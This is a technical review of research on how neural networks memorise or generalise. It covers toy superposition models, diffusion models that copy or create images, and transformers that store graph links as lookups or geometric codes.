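W is a table of 2 by 10,000 weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of 10,000 adjustable constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′ over 50,000 steps, each using the whole training set. Two numbers can't describe 10,000 features, so the network leaves out nearly everything, and what it keeps depends on T.

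### A polygon of examples

With few examples, the columns of W, one per feature, form an untidy scatter when plotted on a plane. The hidden vectors of the training examples, by contrast, form a regular polygon with T corners. Henighan and colleagues measure how much room each example has with a quantity they call its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes example i itself. An example whose hidden vector is at right angles to all the others has dimensionality 1. When the hidden vectors form a regular polygon, the squared cosines add up to T/2, so each example has dimensionality 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions. The dimensionalities in the small networks matched this formula.

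A short calculation shows how a polygon can store the examples. Suppose no two training examples share an active feature, so they are all at right angles. The weights

W = h₁ ⊗ x₁ + h₂ ⊗ x₂ + … + h_T ⊗ x_T

then send each example to its own corner. This is the same sum of key–value pairs as in the matrix memories described earlier. On the way back, the network computes

Wᵀhⱼ = Σᵢ (hᵢ · hⱼ) xᵢ

which is a mixture of all the training examples, with example j weighted most heavily. The constants in b push the other examples' features below zero, and ReLU removes them.

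For exact recall of T examples, the squared distance from the centre to each corner must be at least 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)). This minimum is about 1.4 for five examples, 46 for thirty and 507 for a hundred, so the weights have to grow roughly in proportion to T. With unlimited numerical precision, a network could memorise any number of such examples. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at around 30 examples, so polygons with more corners than that presumably stored their examples less accurately.

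In the ideal case, anyone could read the training examples off the weights, because the columns of W for features from the same example point the same way, and the length of each column is proportional to the feature's value. The toy model connects the two meanings of superposition, since its weights are a sum of training examples and the crowded directions in its hidden layer are data-point features.

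### A pentagon of features

Trained on many examples, the same network instead gives five of the 10,000 features their own directions, arranged as a pentagon, and mostly leaves out the rest. These five features generalise, but only about one example in 200 contains any of them, so the hidden layer holds almost no information about a typical example.

Henighan and colleagues trained four networks for each training-set size, each on a different random set, and found a clear bump in the average test loss at the transition between small and large sets. The bump also appeared in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0 removed it, and training for longer made it larger.

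The bump is tiny in absolute terms. The test loss in the middle range was about 1.01, while a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1, because every input has length 1. The five features learned from plentiful data account for only about 0.05% of the average input's squared length, so even the generalising network reproduces almost none of its input. The experiment is good evidence about how the hidden layer is organised, but it provides little evidence about how useful either kind of code would be in practice.

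### Replications and repeated examples

Henighan and colleagues published their paper with comments and replications by outside researchers. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, trained networks from the published description and found the same three regimes at different sizes.

| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Examples stop forming a regular polygon | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
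| Generalising features appear | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Test loss in between | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences. Henighan and colleagues suspected an unnoticed difference in settings but were not very concerned, because they cared about whether the transition exists, not where it occurs. That seems reasonable for the transition, but a 5,000-fold difference in test loss makes the height of the bump unreliable.

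Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times as likely to be active. He found the same pattern, with the transition about ten times earlier. Double descent also appeared when he changed the loss function or added a ReLU between the layers.

Jermyn then asked what determines when networks switch to learning features. The better-supported explanation was that features have to appear several times, in different combinations, before training can separate them. Networks trained on data of very different sparsity all learned features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. This explanation also agrees with Hobbhahn's earlier transition. However, the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought the explanation was probably incomplete. The other possibility was that weight decay keeps the weights too small for a large polygon, but stronger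 weight decay did not make the switch happen earlier.

His experiments with repeated examples are the most relevant to whether a network can recall examples and use general features at the same time. He trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn features, with one example appearing five times. The network learned four generalising features and used the fifth direction for the repeated example. With more than five repeated examples, it stored five of them and no features.

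Jermyn's explanation compares how much the training loss falls when a model learns a feature and when it memorises an example. If a feature is active with probability q, learning it helps on about Tq of the T training examples. An example has about Nq active features, where N is the total number of features, so memorising an example that appears R times helps with about RNq feature values. Memorising is therefore better when R exceeds T/N, whatever the sparsity. By this rule, an example has to appear more often in a larger training set to be memorised. In his experiments, the boundary was close to 0.4T/N on larger training sets, while smaller ones needed more repeats than T/N.

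### From the toy model to handwritten digits

Henighan and colleagues call their account a "naive mechanistic theory" and say the most obvious open question is whether it applies to real networks. They chose the sparse inputs to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

Chris Olah, one of the authors, made a small attempt at something more realistic, using a classifier for MNIST digits with one hidden layer of 512 units. In such a network an example may activate general features as well as a code of its own, so he looked for the direction v along which it stands out most:

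Dᵢ* = the largest value, over all v, of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Most training digits scored similarly, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to look strange. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorised them, but he called the evidence far from conclusive. Hobbhahn reproduced the result with small deviations and warned that the measure can be hard to compute correctly.

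The experiment lacks a control set of equally strange digits that the network did not train on. An unusual picture can produce unusual activations in any network, so a high score alone is not enough to tell a stored example from an odd input.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

With diffusion models, researchers can vary the training set on a more realistic scale. The network learns to predict a clean picture from a noisy one. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a little way towards its own prediction as the noise level falls. It moves in the direction in which the probability of the noisy picture rises fastest, which is called the score.

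For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for the best possible prediction. Given a noisy picture y and noise of size σ, it is a weighted average of the training pictures:

prediction = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose the training set contains only the numbers 0 and 1, and y is 0.4. If σ is 1, the two weights are nearly equal and the prediction is about 0.48. If σ is 0.1, the weight on 0 is above 0.9999. As the noise falls, the process converges on one training example. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that a diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly could only reproduce training pictures, so anything original in a diffusion model's output comes from failing to achieve that objective perfectly.

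The formula has the form of attention over the training set, with every picture kept separately, as in the exponential memories. Real networks have limited weights and training time, so experiments are needed to measure how closely they approach the formula.

### Two networks with no pictures in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces, at 80 by 80 pixels, and trained pairs of networks on separate sets of N pictures, with N ranging from 1 to 100,000 in powers of ten. They started both networks in each pair from the same noise and compared the resulting faces with each other and with the training sets.

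| Pictures per network | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network produces near-copies of its own training pictures |
| 1,000 | Faces resemble a training picture but are distorted in places |
| 100,000 | The two networks produce nearly identical faces, unlike those in either training set |

When trained on 100,000 pictures, each network also removed noise equally well from training and test pictures. Their outputs did not always match, since in at least one case the networks turned the same noise into two different faces. A similar change occurred with pictures of bedrooms and with a second architecture. Larger pictures needed more training data, but not in proportion to the number of pixels.

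This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a low test loss. If two networks with no training pictures in common compute nearly the same function, that function can depend very little on any individual picture. The result resembles that of the linear model whose final weights were the same for three different training sets, but in a more realistic setting. Each network's output may still be a sum over its training examples, as Domingos's theorem says, but two quite different sums give almost the same answer. The weights of the two networks could still differ, so they might retain traces of individual pictures.

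Capacity probably explains part of the change. These networks had 7.6 million weights. At Morris and colleagues' figure of about 3.6 bits per weight, they could store roughly 27,000 bits per picture when trained on 1,000 faces, but only 270 when trained on 100,000. A 6,400-pixel picture can't fit into 270 bits in any recognisable form. The bits-per-weight figure comes from language models, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

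A network could fail to store its training pictures and still generate bad faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the quality of the new faces to the way the networks remove noise. Near a given picture, the network's output is approximately a sum of patterns, some kept and others suppressed. The kept patterns are waves that follow the picture's contours and smooth regions, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

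To test whether these patterns come from the network or from the photographs, the researchers trained networks on pictures of discs that varied only in position, size and brightness. Five patterns would have been enough for small amounts of noise, but the networks also kept extra waves, which made their results worse. The researchers also scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, all in the same way. This doesn't change the best possible result, since one could unscramble a face, clean it and scramble it again, yet the networks did much worse. So generalisation depends on how well the architecture suits the data as well as on the number of examples. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports that convolutional networks favour harmonic patterns of this kind, but transformers do not appear to.

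### How long training lasts

The amount of data at which copying stops also depends on training time. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 128 to 32,768 pictures of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to grey. They generated 10,000 pictures at various points in training and counted a picture as memorised if the closest training picture was less than a third as far from it as the second closest. They also tracked quality with a standard score of how closely the generated pictures, as a group, resemble real ones.

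In a network with 4 million weights, image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size n of the training set. Copying began after about 300n steps. For 1,000 faces that is about 300,000 steps, so the network produces good new faces for a long time before it starts to copy. At about 330 faces the two times coincide, and with fewer faces copying begins before the pictures reach their best quality.

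Larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to n even when every step used the entire training set. Each picture had then appeared equally often by any given step, so the delay can't be due only to the network training on each picture less often. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that the ideal score has a smooth part, which hardly depends on the particular training set, and a rapidly varying part, which does depend on it, and that networks learn smooth functions first.

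They derive the two times in a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. In this network, training reduces the error along many independent directions, each at its own rate. When the network has many more weights than examples, the rates fall into two groups. Training along the fast directions produces a good approximation to the true score, at rates that do not depend on n. The slow directions fit the individual examples, and the slowest of their rates are proportional to 1/n, so memorising takes a time proportional to n.

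The same network can therefore use general features at one stage of training and copy its examples at a later one. The recovery experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues and by Haim and colleagues both used exceptionally long training, which may well have favoured memorisation.

Training time isn't the whole explanation. Kadkhodaie and colleagues made 1,000 passes through the data in batches of 512, so for training sets above that size the number of steps grew with the number of faces. If something like the 300n rule held there, the networks trained on 1,000 and 100,000 faces should have been about equally close to copying, but only the network trained on 1,000 came near it. Bonnaire and colleagues allow for this, since they expect no copying above a training set size that depends on the network, however long training lasts. Above that size, the network is too small to represent the ideal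 score.

Their experiments covered only networks with 1 to 16 million weights and used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas most people train diffusion models with Adam. On artificial data, training with Adam went through the same two stages in far fewer steps.

### New attractors between copying and generalising

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat a diffusion model as an associative memory. In this view, training stores the images, generation is an attempt to recall one, and the model generalises when recall fails. In older associative memories, storing too many patterns creates spurious states, like the false attractors that Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for in autoencoders.

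The connection comes from an energy function, a surface that is low where pictures are probable:

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(−β‖x − xᵢ‖²)

A large β corresponds to little noise. If the stored items are the numbers −1 and 1, the surface has a single lowest point, at 0, when β is 0.5 or less. As β rises above 0.5, this point splits into two, which move towards −1 and 1.

Pham and colleagues looked for such states in trained networks. They trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches, using 38 training set sizes for each dataset, from two pictures up to the full set. They then generated four times as many pictures from each network as it had trained on. A generated picture counted as memorised if it was very close to a training picture, spurious if it was close to another generated picture but not to any training picture, and generalised if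 it was close to neither.

As the training sets grew, the memorised share fell and the generalised share rose. The spurious share peaked around the transition between the two. The network repeatedly produced one spurious picture, a shirt with a single sleeve, although every similar shirt in the training set had two sleeves or none.

Counting duplicates has a weakness, because generating more pictures makes duplicates more likely. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, compares sets of generated pictures four and eight times the size of the training set. The larger sets contained more spurious pictures near the peak, but the overall pattern was the same.

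Pham and colleagues also added noise to generated pictures and measured how much the network could remove while still returning to the same picture. Memorised and spurious pictures had much larger basins of attraction than generalised ones, which is good evidence that the spurious pictures are real attractors.

It's less clear that the theory explains the spurious states. In the energy function, stored items merge only while some noise remains. As the noise vanishes, the lowest points return to the training examples, which is why Kamb and Ganguli's ideal model only copies them. Spurious states among finished pictures must therefore depend on how a real network departs from the formula. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes an ideal network and that they found spurious states in real networks empirically. They don't claim that these states are mixtures of training pictures.

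The thesis reports that wider networks switch from copying to generalising at larger training sets, as expected if capacity sets the limit. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the training-set size at which copying and good quality begin at the same time hardly depended on the number of weights. Both results can hold, because larger networks reached both stages sooner in their experiments. Capacity should matter more as training continues.

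It is not yet clear how sharp the change is. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes diffusion models as associative memories when there is little training data and as generative models when there is a lot. But Pham and colleagues also show hand-picked pictures from Stable Diffusion, a large public image model, that range from an exact copy of a training picture to quite different ones. A chapter of Pham's thesis on diffusion models for text likewise says that memorisation and generalisation coexist. Jermyn's repeated examples suggest that a network could do both by storing a few frequently repeated items and using general features for everything else.

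### Pictures assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli give the most specific account of where new pictures come from. They start from two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means that the prediction for each pixel depends only on a window around it, and equivariance means that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. They then work out the best possible prediction for a network with these limitations.

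The answer is the earlier weighted average, applied separately at each pixel. The weights depend on how well the window around the pixel matches windows of the same size in the training pictures. Locality alone limits the comparison to training windows in the same position, while both properties together allow matches from any position. Different parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training pictures, producing a mosaic of training patches.

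Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles, each pixel in the finished mosaic equals the central pixel of whichever training patch best matches its surroundings. Suppose the training set has only two pictures, one all black and one all white, and the windows are three pixels square. A picture can then be a finished result if every pixel has the majority colour of its window. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this condition, but stripes one pixel wide do not. The ideal model could produce only two pictures, while the number of pictures the local version can produce grows exponentially with picture size.

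Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on convolutional networks trained on images of digits, clothes and faces, and on CIFAR-10. They started the theory and the trained network from the same noise and compared the finished pictures. Depending on the dataset and architecture, the theory accounted for a median of roughly 89% to 96% of the variation in the network's output. The ideal model, which only copies training pictures, did far worse. The result is impressive because the theory predicts individual new pictures without any training. It has one adjustable quantity, the window size at each stage of generation, which Kamb and Ganguli set by measuring the trained networks.

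The windows start large and shrink to less than about five pixels across near the end. At that stage, each part of the picture develops without information about how many legs there are elsewhere. This explains why the networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of fault in generated pictures. The theory predicted the same mistakes from the same noise.

The theory is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, it explained a median of 77% of the variation over 100 pictures, compared with 48% for the model that only copies. In many cases the network seemed to turn a patch mosaic into a more coherent object. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts that the patch theory closely matches trained convolutional networks,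 and looks for a simpler description that depends on the training data through only a few numbers.

The patch theory also has to be consistent with the copying seen on small training sets. A network restricted to small windows would keep producing mosaics even with ten training pictures, but the networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on up to 100 faces reproduced whole faces. These networks' windows could cover the entire picture, so training could override locality. Bonnaire and colleagues argue more generally that limits built into the architecture can't be the main reason copying stops, since networks with the same limits still copy when trained on little data.

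### Is a patch mosaic storage, a relation or generalisation?

This is arguably storage because, in the theory, every pixel value comes from a particular training patch. Kadkhodaie and colleagues similarly called it a type of memorisation when their network, trained on 100 bedroom images, produced combinations of training patches, though Kamb and Ganguli call much the same behaviour creativity.

The theory calculates its predictions from the training pictures, so a close match between those predictions and the network's output does not show that the network's weights contain patches of those pictures. Nobody in these experiments extracted patches from the weights. Even if someone had, a patch five pixels wide showing plain sky or the edge of a sleeve could come from thousands of pictures, so it would not be a recoverable training example in the sense used by Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

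In the experiment with two networks, the two sets of 100,000 faces contain almost the same small patches, so a patch mosaic built from either set would probably look much the same. The agreement between the networks is strong evidence that they do not depend on particular faces, but they could still be storing small pieces of faces that occur in both sets.

A mosaic also depends on relations between parts, because neighbouring windows must match where they overlap. If one training photograph shows part A beside part B, and another shows B beside C, a generated picture can contain all three in a row although no training picture does. This resembles the chain from Ada to Boris to Clara. But each link appears within a single training patch, and the longer arrangement emerges during the many steps of generation. Nothing here suggests that the weights store the connection between A and C in advance.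 The three-legged trousers show that the network can get relations between distant parts wrong, in this case the number of legs.

Whether a mosaic counts as generalisation depends on the source of the training pictures. If the source produces only black pictures and white pictures, every striped picture is an error, even though it is new. The case for generalisation is stronger with faces and clothes, because many new combinations of local parts are plausible pictures of the same kind, and the networks produce them without having seen them.

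Small convolutional networks seem best described as generalising over local parts. They can combine those parts into pictures that were not in their training data, but the evidence that they store relations covers only relations within the window. Attention layers seem to extend this range, though Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative account of how to future work.

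## Experiments with memorised graphs

A diffusion model can put A, B and C in a row without its weights holding any connection between A and C. To find out whether weights ever hold such a connection in advance, a researcher needs to know exactly which facts the training data contained. This is easy with graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. If each training example consists of one link, no example contains an indirect connection. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained sequence models on graphs in this way, and theirs is probably the most direct test so far of whether networks store relations that no training example contains.

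### Two ways to store the same links

Each node in these experiments is a token with its own embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and can change during training. Given node u, the model assigns every node v a score f(u)[v]. It has memorised the graph when, for every u, the neighbours of u get the highest scores.

In an associative lookup, the codes stay arbitrary and roughly at right angles, and a matrix W holds the links:

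f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(u) ⊗ Φ(v), summed over the links

Here Φ(u) is the code of node u. This is the same sum of outer products whose capacity Nichani and colleagues calculated. Linked pairs score high and all other pairs score near zero.

A geometric memory has no matrix in the middle. The score is just the dot product of the two codes:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Training therefore has to arrange the codes so that neighbours match. In a geometric memory, the scores also reflect how close two nodes are across several links. In a summary for general readers, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the lookup to a table of countries and their neighbours, and the geometric memory to an atlas.

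A chain of four nodes, a–b–c–d, shows the difference. Suitable geometric codes come from the graph's Laplacian, the matrix D − A, where A has a 1 for every linked pair and D lists how many links each node has. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of values over the nodes. If a pattern is scaled to length 1, its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared differences across the links. A constant pattern has no differences, so its eigenvalue is 0. The next pattern on the chain, with an eigenvalue of 0.59, is

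(0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65)

Of all patterns of length 1 that are centred on zero, this one keeps linked nodes closest together. Using each node's value as its one-number code gives the following scores.

| Pair | Links apart | Lookup score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| b–c | 1 | 1 | −0.07 |
| a–c | 2 | 0 | −0.18 |
| a–d | 3 | 0 | −0.43 |

The lookup gives both a–c and a–d a score of zero. The geometric codes rank a–c above a–d, although neither pair occurred in training.

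This ranking depends on giving more weight to the patterns that vary slowly from node to node. The chain has three non-constant patterns, and if all three contribute equally to the codes, every pair of different nodes scores −0.25, so the scores no longer reflect distance.

Even a perfect geometric memory of this simple form can't store the direction of a relation. The dot product is the same in either order, so it could show that Ada and Clara are two links apart but not which of them taught the other's teacher.

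### The path-star task

The main experiment, outlined in the first section, uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. Given the last node, or leaf, of a path, the model must produce the whole path from the root. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the original version of this task so that models that learn by predicting the next token would fail. Here, the model trains on every individual link and 75% of the full paths, and is tested on the rest.

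Only the first step away from the root is difficult, because the model has to choose among 10,000 possible first steps by working out which path ends in the given leaf. After that, each node has one continuation, which the model can recall as a single link. If each path has six nodes, counting the root, a model relying on lookup would have to step back from the leaf four times before producing any output.

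Learning to chain lookups like this should be hard, because a network that gets three of the four lookups right still outputs the wrong node and has no lower loss than one that guesses. The loss therefore gives little indication of which way to adjust the weights, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than a theorem. They acknowledge that most existing proofs only show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that a particular function is.

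Earlier experiments on this kind of reasoning often helped the model with the intermediate steps, for example by starting with shorter paths or testing on paths that overlapped with training paths. In the experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, all paths had the same length and shared only the root. In the strictest version, they trained the model on single links and on the first step alone, so it got no feedback about later steps.

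On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer still chose the right first step for unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, while guessing among 10,000 paths would succeed 0.01% of the time. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also learned the task.

A geometric memory would make the task much easier. On a path-star graph, the slowest patterns are zero at the root and grow along each path, with different signs on different paths. If each path has three nodes after the root, their relative values are 0.33, 0.59 and 0.74. If the codes contain all of these patterns equally, a leaf scores 0.24 with the first node of its own path and almost exactly zero with the first nodes of the other 9,999. The model then only has to pick the neighbour of the root that best matches the leaf, which takes one step however long the path is.

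The codes in the 50,000-node model had only a few hundred numbers each, so the directions for 10,000 paths couldn't all be at right angles to each other. Crosstalk between paths would still be tolerable, because the largest of 10,000 overlaps between random directions in 384 dimensions is typically about 0.2, compared with 1 for a direction's overlap with itself.

In the original version of the task, each prompt contained a new graph, and the same kind of transformer did no better than chance, even on small graphs. When the model is trained on one fixed graph, each node has a permanent code that can come to reflect its position. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the codes at their random starting values, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

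The frozen run also helps answer the objection that the model might have used blank tokens to carry out a hidden chain of lookups. These tokens were inserted between the leaf and the answer to speed up training, one for each node on the path in the large-graph settings. But a chain of lookups doesn't need specially arranged codes, so the frozen model should have been able to learn it too. Its failure is reasonable evidence against the objection, although a failure in one architecture doesn't prove that no network could learn such a chain.

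### What the codes contain before anyone asks for a path

The codes are stronger evidence of stored relations than success on unseen paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the code of each unseen path's leaf with the codes of the first nodes of all the unseen paths. Leaves were clearly closest to the first nodes of their own paths, although no training example had contained both.

They then trained models only on single links, with no paths. The pattern persisted in the transformer and was much stronger in Mamba. This meets the first section's condition for calling a relation stored rather than worked out on demand.

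To check whether a network could use this information, they further trained a links-only model on the first step of some of the paths. It briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths, then usually deteriorated. Choosing the best moment overstates the model's performance, but with thousands of possible answers, high accuracy at any moment is very unlikely to be luck. The links-only model therefore probably contained a usable map of the graph.

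A picture in which neighbouring nodes sit close together would have been weaker evidence. For instance, the chain could have the codes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Each code has a dot product of 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the other codes. These codes are organised but contain no more information than a lookup table. Two-dimensional plots can also make the arrangement look more global than it is, because the plotting method may add structure.

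Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore also compared all pairs of nodes in four small graphs: a path-star, a four-by-four grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two separate pieces. In a transformer trained on the links of the ring, the similarity between nodes fell gradually with their distance around the ring. If the transformer had stored the links as a lookup table, similarity would have dropped sharply after the nearest neighbours.

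### Why a lookup doesn't win

Both kinds of memory fit the training links perfectly, so something must favour the geometric one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues test several obvious candidates.

Training on paths might favour codes that help with finding paths. But the geometry also appeared in the experiments that trained only on links, so path training isn't necessary for it, though it could still strengthen it.

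Limited capacity does not seem to be what makes the codes share information. Nichani and colleagues' theorem implies that one layer with codes of about 400 numbers can hold on the order of 160,000 arbitrary pairs, more than the 100,000 needed to store 50,000 links in both directions. The theorem ignores constant factors, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested capacity directly on the small graphs. They froze the codes of a simple network and trained a single matrix between them, so the network could only store the links as a lookup, and it memorised every link. The same network with trainable codes became geometric, even with codes of 512 numbers for a graph of 15 nodes and without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

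These control runs also show that a geometric memory isn't inevitable. When the researchers trained on the ring from starting codes with entries of about 1, instead of the usual value of about 0.02, and used a low learning rate and no regularisation, the network learned a pure lookup. To test for geometry, they removed every connection in the middle layer except a separate scaling of each direction in the codes, then checked whether linked pairs still scored above unlinked ones. The smallest gap between linked and unlinked pairs' scores was 7.87 in a geometric run and −0.75 in the lookup run. With the larger starting codes, raising the learning rate, weight decay or dropout made the memory more geometric.

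The starting values may be at least part of the answer. Codes with 512 entries start with a length of about 0.45 in one case and 23 in the other, so the same amount of movement reorganises the short codes far more than the long ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues discuss a related distinction between training that changes a network's features and training that barely moves them, but they consider the comparison contentious because building a lookup also requires large changes to the weights.

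Speed isn't the general explanation for why networks learn a geometry rather than a lookup, because wide networks became geometric even though gradient descent could find a lookup quickly. With frozen codes of 512 numbers, the lookup memorised all four small graphs within two steps. With trainable codes, the geometry took about 100 steps to form in one comparison and about 200 in a wider set of runs. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the lookup used a learning rate of 0.1, at which the geometry did not form at all. The two-step result also depends on wide codes. With only 32 numbers per code, the lookup took roughly 500 steps on the path-star and the grid.

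Noroozizadeh and colleagues go further and claim, based partly on other studies, that models typically first store links as a lookup table and reorganise them later. In those studies, transformers learned individual facts well before they could combine them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that memorising a graph may be the simplest known example of grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

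The last candidate is brevity, because many theories of deep learning hold that training finds short descriptions of the data. For the path-star graph, however, a geometric code is not shorter than a lookup table. A lookup table lists one neighbour per link, which takes |E| log₂|V| bits for |E| links and |V| nodes, or about 780,000 bits for 10,000 paths of six nodes. A compact geometric code needs about |V| log₂d log₂ℓ bits for d paths of ℓ nodes, or about 1.7 million bits for the same graph, ignoring constants. Counting the different ways to assign the 50,000 names to positions shows that any method needs at least about 590,000 bits on average. The names are arbitrary, so there is hardly any pattern for either kind of memory to compress.

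Comparing the norm of the weights instead of the number of bits gives a similar result. The lookup's norm is at most √|E| and the geometric memory's is at least √|V|, and these bounds are almost equal here. Storing both directions of each link multiplies the lookup's norm by √2, but on the small graphs the geometry also appeared when the transformer saw only one direction.

A subtler version of the brevity argument is that gradient descent on a model with several multiplied layers tends to fill in a table's missing entries with a simple pattern. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reply that training on every link leaves no entries missing. But they concede that this doesn't fully exclude the effect, because many scores lead to the same correct answers. They also leave open whether another measure of simplicity, such as how flat the loss is around the solution, would favour geometry.

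It remains unexplained why gradient descent produces a geometric memory when a lookup is just as short and quicker to find. They call this the memorisation puzzle. Their tests are good evidence against the simple forms of the usual explanations. I would put less weight on the word "unclear" in their title than on the fact that the outcome depends on starting values and learning rate, which gives researchers something definite to investigate.

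### How the geometry forms in a simpler model

To see where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a network that scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their codes, with no layers in between. The network turns the scores into probabilities and trains on single links. It resembles Node2Vec, an older method for giving the nodes of a graph useful codes. Such a network can store the links as a lookup table only in special cases, for example when it has a separate dimension for every link.

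If the rows of a table V are the codes, each training step changes them by

ΔV = η C V, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, D⁻¹A contains the true probabilities (each neighbour of a node is equally likely), and P contains the network's current predictions. Each node's code therefore moves towards the codes of its neighbours and away from the codes of nodes that the network wrongly predicts.

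At the start, the codes are nearly at right angles. If they are also long enough, each node matches only itself, so P is close to the identity matrix and C is close to a negative Laplacian. Updates using C then shrink every non-constant pattern, and those that differ most between neighbours shrink fastest. On the four-node chain, with the plain Laplacian and a learning rate of 0.1, the three non-constant patterns would shrink to 30%, 1% and 0.02% of their original size after 20 steps if C stayed fixed.

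If C stayed fixed, all three would eventually vanish. But as the codes stop being at right angles to each other, the predictions change and the shrinking slows, stopping first for the slowest patterns. The codes end up containing only patterns that C sends to zero, so the updates stop. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this preference for slow patterns a spectral bias.

Earlier theories explained similar biases by assuming short codes, regularisation, training on distant pairs or early stopping. None of these was needed here. Even with codes of 100 numbers, far more than the number of nodes, the network used only two dimensions for the ring and for the grid.

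The account is partly a proof and partly a description of what happened on small graphs. It assumes that turning scores into probabilities leaves the patterns unchanged, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but cannot explain. Very long training can also make the constant pattern dominate until all nodes have the same code, so stopping early may be necessary after all, though for a different reason than in the older theories.

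### What this leaves unexplained in transformers

A lookup is almost impossible in the simple network, so that network can't explain why a transformer, which could use a lookup, ends up with something else. The transformers' codes resembled the simple network's but were less orderly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory, but they don't yet know how to separate them in a network with many layers.

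Some of the disorder arises from a correction that stops the model naming a node as its own neighbour. In the four-node chain, node a scores 0.43 with itself and only 0.18 with b, so a purely geometric model would make this mistake. A network with a middle layer can correct it by subtracting the fastest pattern, (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), in which neighbours have opposite signs. Subtracting it with a weight of 2 changes node a's scores to 0.28 with itself, 0.53 with b, −0.53 with c and −0.28 with d. The model now recalls the right neighbour, but d scores above c, so the scores no longer reflect distance.

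Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such zigzag patterns in networks with several layers and those with separate input and output codes. The patterns usually disappeared when they added links from each node to itself, which removes the need for the correction. They still count zigzagging codes as geometric, because a simple readout trained on the slow patterns could recover the distances. Under this much broader definition, a network can have a geometric memory even if its own outputs don't reflect the indirect relations.

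The example also shows why recall from a geometric memory is approximate. A lookup with codes at right angles returns each link exactly, but geometric codes have to fit many links at once. Two unlinked nodes in similar positions may therefore look like neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect that this could cause a model to produce false associations and make individual facts harder to edit.

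### Limits and an attempted replication

All of these results come from small or medium-sized models trained from scratch on artificial graphs, with one token per node. On large path-star graphs, the transformer also had to train on every link in both directions. When trained only on forward links, it struggled to produce paths in either direction. When trained only on backward links, it could produce many paths from leaf to root on the smaller graphs but failed from root to leaf. This may be related to the reversal curse, in which language models fail to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't say whether one-way training damages the geometry or only the model's ability to use it.

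Accuracy was lower on harder graphs. When every node after the root had two branches, the transformer still beat chance on unseen paths, but it did much worse when the test paths came from entire branches left out of path training.

Poveda (2026), in *Geometric Memory Reproduction*, describes an unreviewed attempt to repeat the experiments on a much smaller scale. The results are mixed:

| Experiment | Trainable codes | Frozen codes |
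|---|---|---|
| Whole paths, about 1,100 nodes | about 60% | 0%, with less training |
| Whole paths, small graphs, five path lengths | 0% | 0% |
| First step only, small graph | 100% | 33% |

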